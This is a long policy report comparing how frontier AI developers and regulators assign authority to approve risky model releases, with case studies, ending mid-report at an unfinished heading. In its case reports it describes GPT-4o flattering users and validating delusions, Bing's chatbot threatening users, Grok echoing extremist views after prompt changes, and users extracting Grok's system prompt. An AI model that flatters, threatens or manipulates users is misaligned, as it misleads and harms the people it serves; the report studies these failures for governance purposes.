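Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval. Without such a request, a review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that too much is missing, so nobody can block that finding.

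Whether a review is compulsory also depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

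Even a full doubling on METR's measure might not meet the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. Whoever writes the definitions therefore has a lot of power, and can decide whether a review happens before it ever comes to a vote.

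The reviews also come late, because in the ordinary process the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report before outside reviewers receive it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust look at the report, which would at least give directors an independent opinion to work from.

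### Who can change the rules

An executive who can change a safety policy can remove a constraint instead of violating it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides.

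OpenAI has a separate process for changing the Frontier Governance Framework. Several senior staff, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them within 30 days of making them. Anthropic publishes its own changes no later than the day they take effect.

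Anthropic's arrangement makes the rules harder for the chief executive to change, but it did not prevent the company's biggest retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

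Dropping the pause made the people who approve decisions more important. Under the old rule, an executive who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards had to break a public promise or get the policy changed. Now the chief executive and the officer weigh the risks against the benefits. A fixed rule would have bound an executive who was too optimistic, though such a rule can be badly designed, and stopping alone might achieve little if less careful companies carried on.

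The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He still thought the vetoes it gave the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust over big advances in capability were among its most important elements. The board and the Trust have that veto only when marginal risk is central to the case. Otherwise, the executives decide first and then inform them. The board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores its concerns, but that is a drastic way to stop one release.

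In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that if AI becomes able to automate AI research, developers will probably need internal controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing their models. It has not committed to following these recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

### A 14-day wait that needs no approver

Anthropic added a waiting period at the end of November 2026. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on future ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which then helps build the next one.

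A fixed wait has some advantages over an approval. Executives in a hurry can't argue that their model is a special case, and an auditor can test the rule by searching the company's records for research use before day 15. But fourteen days could pass without anyone learning anything new about the model. The wait would do more good if the Responsible Scaling Officer had to examine test results from those two weeks before research use could begin.

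The wait also has less protection than the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the laws he would like to see, and hoped to formalise them over time. The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not include the wait, so the rule that the board must approve policy changes does not seem to cover it. Until Anthropic writes the wait into the policy, the company could probably drop it without a vote, though with some damage to its reputation.

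The Straits Times reported that Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up only about 12% of the time between models, compared with about 75% for a 90-day wait.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

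### Google DeepMind and four other developers

Google DeepMind is much less specific about who decides. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept a model's risks, but does not identify that function. It could be a committee of independent experts or a single executive who wants the launch to go ahead. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that might approve the company's plans, including an AGI Safety Council. Listing the current members on a web page would let outsiders see who is accountable, without the company having to revise its policy after every reorganisation.

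Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in 2025. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a high-risk model. They first receive a recommendation, which must include an argument that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. Because the executives can delegate the decision, it is hard to know how senior the person making it is.

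Meta's framework had research and product teams review the residual risk, with help from reviewers in other fields where needed. A leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta did not say which leaders were on the team or whether any worked outside product development.

At Amazon, if a model crosses a critical threshold, the testers report this to the head of the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Reporting to all three prevents the head of model development from withholding the result from the other two. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment.

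xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Owning a risk is a duty to reduce it, which may or may not come with the authority to refuse a release. All four companies can revise these arrangements whenever they like, so the 2025 documents are only a guide to how they decide now.

### Whether anyone uses these powers

The frameworks describe people's powers, but outsiders need other evidence to learn whether anyone uses them. If OpenAI's board has never reversed a release, that is as hard to interpret as a software change board never refusing a change. It would help to know how often OpenAI's chief executive has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and how many changes Anthropic's Trust has asked for. Neither company commits in its framework to publishing these figures.

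About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside organisation to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the board received a Risk Report promptly, but does not judge whether the company was right to approve it. Anthropic must also share each unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the company's actions didn't match it.

OpenAI has also begun giving outsiders access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. They may discover that a safeguard doesn't work, but their assignments concern the models and safeguards, so an evaluator studying a training run might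 never learn that an executive had overruled a committee.

California sued OpenAI the same month, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's written procedures can neither prove nor refute this allegation. Bonta had agreed to the 2025 restructuring that strengthened the Safety and Security Committee. If the case goes to trial, lawyers may be able to obtain the committee's minutes and show what its members knew and when.

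### The developers compared

The table shows how each company approves a high-risk model, according to its published documents. A dash marks a role that the company has not clearly assigned.

| Developer | Who drafts | Who advises | Who decides | Who is told afterwards | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, with no deadline | The board can reverse a decision, and the committee can halt a release |
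| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Internal experts | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, promptly | – |
| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | Internal experts | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | The same two executives, with the approval of the board and the Trust | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | "The appropriate governance function" | – | – |
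| Microsoft (2025) | – | Staff who make the recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | – | – |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | Reviewers from other fields, where needed | A leadership team | – | – |
| Amazon (2025) | Staff who run the tests | – | Senior leaders | – | – |
| xAI (2025) | – | – | – | – | – |

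## What laws and standards require

Developers wrote their own frameworks, and the law leaves most choices about who makes decisions up to them. The European Union goes furthest in telling developers how to divide responsibility for severe risks. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their own arrangements and follow them. None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's consent before releasing a model or gives a safety officer a veto.

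### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from those models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part on a non-profit's website, includes Commitment 8, on who is in charge. A company must clearly define four responsibilities:

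| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, or an independent body such as a council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the risk work, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
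| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the risk work is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The company divides these responsibilities, in whatever way suits its structure, among the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal and external auditors it has.

The last column of the table is a safe harbour. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have defined its responsibilities properly if it adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks. A company may choose a different structure, but must then persuade the regulator that it is clear enough.

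The main test of independence is that the executive who monitors the risks must not also run the work that creates them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, so to use the safe harbour the company would have to either show that he does not run research or give the monitoring to another executive. Small and medium-sized companies also need an executive to do the monitoring, but they can apparently choose one who runs research.

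The Code does not require this executive and the head of product to have separate reporting lines, and it does not forbid paying them both a bonus for a launch. Its examples of a healthy risk culture do include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It also requires the company to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is important because a safety team can't test a large model without it.

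The Code does not require a veto. A company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify who decides this, so a chief executive could do so over the chief risk officer's objection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which sets out criteria for scoring developers' policies, includes similar roles and also describes the executive risk officer's job as advice and oversight.

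A chief executive who overruled the risk officer would still leave some evidence. By the time it releases a model, the company must give the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, a report that justifies accepting the risks and describes how it decided to proceed. It must also keep records of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office learns about the release but doesn't have to approve it. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends a shorter report without delay.

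Companies may have found the division of responsibilities hard to interpret. In October 2026 the Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8 with a legal analysis and a checklist. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because they needed the most clarification.

### How binding the Code is

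Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. But following it is not conclusive proof, because only official EU technical standards create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A company could therefore adopt all four arrangements in the table and still break the Act by assessing its risks badly.

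Most of the relevant companies have signed, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that Meta has not. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and make a company restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and describes its formal powers as a fallback in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

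The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists their safety topics as model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The list does not include the division of responsibility. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response. This could lead to questions about who approved what.

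Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. This is a particular problem for Commitment 8, because an organisation chart can show that a company has a chief risk officer but not whether anyone listens to them.

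### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

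Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Two of the required topics concern authority. The company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework.

The two laws list almost identical topics but require different levels of detail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A sentence saying that senior leaders review major risks might be enough in California, but New York's officials would have better grounds to ask which leaders review them and what those leaders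 can refuse.

Neither law specifies who in a company should decide, whether the reviewer must be independent, or whether anyone should have a veto. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

The laws still have some force, because both require a developer to comply with its own framework. If a company's framework requires a safety committee to review every release, releasing a model without that review breaks the law. This makes a voluntary promise more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment with vague wording, such as Google DeepMind's "the appropriate governance function", would be very hard to violate.

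A company can also change its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore remove the committee's review, release the model and tell the public almost a month later.

The states differ in a few other ways that affect internal governance:

- California requires large developers to provide a channel through which staff can anonymously report serious dangers or violations. New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers.
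- Both states require summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while in New York the state must agree to it.
- New York requires large developers to file a statement that identifies their main owners and three contacts for official inquiries.

These contacts answer letters from the state and don't need to have any authority over safety. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier account of the law from January 2026, listed a duty to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended Act does not include this duty in its list of what a framework must cover.

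New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer with revenue just over $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum EU fine is at least 3% of turnover. New York may partly make up for its lower fines by checking frameworks more closely. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review them. It also reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027.

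### The three lines model

The EU's four responsibilities closely resemble the three lines model, which banks and other large companies have used for years. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020. The first line runs the activity and manages its risks, the second line helps and challenges the first, and the third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are working. The board oversees all three.

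In the invented company with the looser safety filter, the engineering lead and the product executive are the first line. They build the filter, test it and answer for its failures. The safety officer, the second line, decides what tests a change needs and questions the results, but doesn't automatically have a veto. An internal auditor, who reports to the board, checks whether the company followed its own process, not whether 0.6 is a sensible setting. For instance, the auditor checks whether the safety officer saw the test results before the change went live.

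The auditor can do much of this by sampling. Suppose engineers skip the required approval for one filter change in 20. An auditor who checks 20 changes at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁰), and checking 60 raises the chance to about 95%. If engineers skip approval for only one change in 100, checking 60 finds a violation about 45% of the time. It makes sense to sample changes to the rude-language filter and to check every change to the weapons filter, since weapons filter changes should be few.

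AI safety teams don't fit neatly into the model, because they often build safeguards as well as judge them. A team that designs the weapons filter is doing first-line work, and if it also decides whether the filter is good enough, it is doing second-line work too. The Institute's 2020 version lets companies combine the two lines, so the EU's safe harbour is stricter on this point. A developer could separate the roles by having one group build safeguards and another, under a different executive, attack them.

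### Designing an internal audit

The third line, internal audit, is probably the least developed at AI companies. Outside evaluators test particular models, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues reported little evidence in late 2025 that anyone checked a developer's governance as a whole. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses what auditors should examine, what they should be allowed to see, who should do the audits and how often.

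Auditors could examine three things:

| Subject of the audit | Example | Cost and disruption | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether a filter still works when people try to evade it | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring detects misuse and staff respond | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Whether the right people approved a release, with the right information | Low | Slowly |

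Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and did not measure costs at real developers. The ratings seem plausible, because an auditor can examine approvals mostly through interviews and documents, without scarce AI expertise. Governance audits offer the most information for the money about who approves safety decisions. An auditor could find out how often executives overruled the safety officer and whether the board heard about it.

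However, safeguards can fail even when governance looks sound on paper. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had failed to fix known security flaws, which attackers exploited. An auditor who confirms that the safety officer signed every filter change should also check a few of the filters.

The company can employ its own auditors, hire outsiders or combine the two. Employees know the organisation and can see secret material without taking it outside the company, but the public may not trust them. In-house auditors may also have to audit work they recently did, so a company that recruits them from its safety team needs a cooling-off period. Outsiders can start quickly and look more independent, but they may know less about the technology, and a firm that also sells consulting to the developer has a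 conflict of interest. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Companies can also change the mix over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and moved it largely in-house by 2024.

Companies in most industries audit their riskiest activities about once a year. Major AI models were appearing roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three of them between annual audits. Auditing everything every quarter would take a lot of staff time away from safety work. It might be better to audit governance once a year, audit the fastest-changing safeguards more often, and hold a special review after an incident. A quick special review takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow to stop a bad release but fast enough to influence the next one.

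To find out how decisions are actually made, auditors also need interviews, incident records and sometimes technical logs, because policies and organisation charts describe only the intended process. Each extra person with access to secret files adds some security risk, which developers can limit with temporary access or a secure room. Developers can also ask outsiders to rely on written answers, as METR mostly did when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, but this gives the developer more control over what the reviewer learns.

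### The objection about paperwork and scarce experts

Separate lines could waste the time of the people a safety programme needs most. Very few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the product team, the safety officer and the auditors each need such a person, the company either hires three or moves one away from building safeguards. Each line may also ask engineers for the same documents in a different format. Gomez and colleagues mention "assurance fatigue", in which audits become so frequent that they wear staff out. The extra signatures may then protect nobody, just as compulsory double checks in the Sydney hospital made no detectable difference to errors.

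Third-line auditors need to confirm that somebody competent ran the biology tests, that nobody removed the bad results and that the person who approved the release saw them. They don't need to repeat the tests themselves. Good record-keeping makes these checks fairly easy, especially if all three lines use the same documents.

The reply works less well for the second line. A safety officer who can't understand the biology tests depends on the engineering lead's explanation, so the officer's authority is mostly formal. Here the company needs to duplicate expertise, but only where a mistake could be severe. For the rest of the work, the safety officer can rely on tests that the first line runs and the second line spot-checks.

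### NIST, ISO and US bank guidance

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations document roles clearly and that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also recommends regular assessments that involve outside assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system, but it does not require them to approve anything.

One company may build a large AI model and another may sell a product based on it, so applying the framework also means deciding which company should do the work. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests giving each task to the company with the best information or ability to do it. For example, a developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, while a hospital software firm would test how doctors use it.

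ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority, and the organisation must have impartial auditors carry out internal audits. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification shows that a management system exists, but a company could be certified while letting a product executive approve every release alone.

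US bank supervisors came closer to requiring independent approval. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as pricing loans. They told banks that the people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who build or use it, and should have no stake in the result. Validators should also have enough expertise, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. Control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could allow temporary use before validation was complete, but with deadlines and limits.

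An AI developer could copy that last idea. For example, a safety officer who isn't ready to approve a model could let 50 employees use it for two weeks, after which their access would end unless the officer renewed it. A loan model is easier to validate than the developer's model in one respect, because the bank eventually sees which borrowers repay.

### Named roles, independent review and independent approval

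The requirements are strongest on naming roles and weakest on independent approval.

| Source | Named roles | Independent review | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, under the safe harbour | No |
| California's SB 53 | The company describes its own governance | The company describes how it approaches the use of outside assessors | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, in detail, plus three contacts | The same, in detail | No |
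| Three lines model | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST's framework | Yes | Recommended | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Internal audits | No |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the power to restrict a model's use |

Lawmakers have some reason not to require that a safety officer hold a veto over model releases. Such a rule would be hard to design for companies with very different structures, and a chief executive could appoint somebody who never used the veto. But a developer could bind itself under existing laws by writing the veto into its published framework. Releasing a model over the officer's objection would then be illegal in California, and from January in New York, unless the company first changed the framework.

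## Case reports: approvals that were bypassed, overruled or upheld

Approval rules matter most when people are in a hurry or want a particular answer. The best public evidence of how well the rules work under that pressure comes from individual cases. In some cases staff skipped an approval or managers overruled the experts, while in others a company delayed or cancelled a product after a review.

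The public cases are a skewed sample, because a dangerous change that a reviewer blocks rarely makes the news and companies often keep such decisions private. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025).

Counting public failures doesn't show how well reviewers catch dangerous changes. Suppose one company's reviewers face 200 dangerous changes and block 95% of them, while another's face 20 and block half. Each company lets 10 through. If one in five of those becomes a public scandal, each company will have two, and an outsider counting scandals would rate the two sets of reviewers as equally good.

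Incident databases that rely on press coverage repeat its mistakes. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in one such database, says that OpenAI paused development of its model Astra, but OpenAI says it delayed parts of the work.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed it after users complained.

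Early on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began answering posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that an unauthorised change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. It did not name the person responsible. Reporters pointed out that Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, but that is not evidence that he ordered the change.

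xAI admitted that the person had got around its existing process for reviewing prompt changes. The company therefore had a review rule by May, but at least one employee had the technical ability to ignore it. In Clark and Wilson's model, by contrast, users can change important data only through a certified procedure, so nobody could have edited the live prompt directly.

The company announced extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and promised a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock.

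Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. According to xAI, the update made the bot use outdated code for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore echoed users who posted extremist views.

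Reporters had focused on a different instruction, that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added it to the published prompt a few days before the scandal and deleted it as the scandal grew. The promise to publish prompts was of some use, because it let outsiders spot this.

It is harder to say whether the review rule worked, because xAI did not reveal who had seen the July changes beforehand. It did not call them unauthorised, though it had described the May change that way. If a second employee approved them, the company followed its rule and the reviewer missed the danger. Alternatively, the rule may have covered the text of the prompt but not the code that supplied it, or somebody may have skipped the review again.

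The line about politically incorrect claims, at least, seems most likely to have been a mistake that passed review. xAI published the line, and Musk had complained in June that Grok was repeating what the traditional media said. A reviewer who worked for Musk would have had little reason to object. Separation of duties can stop an employee who acts alone, but it offers much less protection against a bad change that management wants.

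The monitoring team also performed poorly. The public chatbot posted antisemitic remarks for sixteen hours, even though restoring an old prompt takes minutes.

### A test in India without the safety board's approval

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022, before the board approved it. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had heard about the test from others at the company.

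Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said instead that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

In this report's terms, the joint board ratified the test. Even if the board could have ordered Microsoft to stop, some users had already received the model's answers. According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing to prevent a wider release after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft's public launch of the new Bing in February 2023 became notorious for conversations in which the chatbot threatened users or said it loved them.

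Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that OpenAI's directors attended a six-hour meeting at which nobody mentioned the missed approval, and that one of them learned of it afterwards from an employee in the hallway. Hagey also writes that, in the same period, Altman told directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

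Two companies shared this approval, so each could have assumed that the other would notice a breach. The directors were even worse placed, because they depended on executives to report it. A director who can read the list of approvals directly, as Toner eventually did, doesn't have to rely on a chance meeting in a hallway to learn of a breach. Neither company publicly described any change to the approval process in response to the test.

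### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update before releasing it. The release finished on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they described delusions or bad plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the old version the next day.

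A week after the release, OpenAI explained the decision in a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare them with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could check this impression. It released the update because of the good results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

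The A/B test was poor evidence of whether the update was sycophantic, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that one update in ten is too sycophantic, and that 80% of sycophantic updates win their A/B test, compared with 60% of sound ones (these numbers are invented). A win then *raises* the chance that the update is sycophantic, from 10% to about 13%. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about half of sycophantic updates and only a tenth of sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update that won its test, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to about 43%. In this example, the vague unease of a few testers is much better evidence of sycophancy than the A/B result.

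The update's training had a similar flaw. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. The same preference for pleasant answers shaped the model and helped it pass the test, so the errors in training and testing were correlated.

OpenAI and outside reporters disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the people who approved the release had received a more specific objection than OpenAI's post suggests.

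OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It would announce small updates too, after wrongly expecting this one to be too subtle to mention.

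OpenAI's promise to block launches addresses the mistake directly, but the company did not say who could block one. If the testers can only report their unease to the same executives, those executives could again decide that the numbers matter more. If OpenAI recorded each override, it could later compare the testers' track record with that of the A/B tests.

### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

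NASA's managers also discounted engineers who were worried but couldn't prove they were right. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who studied video of the launch wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, perhaps from military satellites, to see how bad the damage was.

The Mission Management Team, the managers who ran the flight, had the authority to get the pictures. Its chair, Linda Ham, stopped a request to the military after finding no one who would say the pictures were formally required. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

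The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the managers had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but here they had to show that it was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do so. The board also noted that Ham was due to help manage the next launch. NASA might have had to delay that launch if it had decided that the foam was a serious danger.

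One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote in an email that the refusal to seek pictures was "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it to the managers. A formal veto might not have helped someone who was reluctant even to send an email. The board therefore wanted an organisation with its own money and staff whose ordinary job was to make such decisions.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded by NASA's headquarters, with no responsibility for the shuttle's costs or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers, which are permissions to depart from a technical requirement, so shuttle managers could no longer exempt themselves from their own safety rules. The authority would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and independently check whether a shuttle was ready to launch.

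NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who passed it on to selected engineers called technical warrant holders. From 2006, it moved most of this authority to the engineering departments of its regional centres. This kept the authority outside the programmes' chain of command but brought it closer to the daily work. Later rules set up parallel authorities for safety and for health.

Under those rules, the decision to accept a risk to people needs several kinds of consent:

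- The technical authorities must agree with the decision on its technical merits.
- The safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable.
- The people who will take the risk, such as the astronauts, must consent to it.
- The programme manager must formally accept it.

AI developers have no close equivalent to the third item, because they can't ask every user of a model and every member of the public. They could easily copy the other items.

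NASA's arrangement lets an engineer who disagrees take a formal dissent up through the hierarchy, as far as the head of the agency, but it isn't an absolute veto. While the dissent is pending, the programme manager may go ahead at risk, but must inform managers and technical authorities at the next level up.

In June 2006, soon after the new system began, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off part of its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the danger was mainly to the shuttle because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged Discovery. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they also thought the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery took off on 4 July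 and returned safely.

One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 5% chance of disaster would also usually succeed. But the decision was much better organised than the one in 2003. The objectors were senior people with a formal vote, the administrator had to answer their specific argument, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

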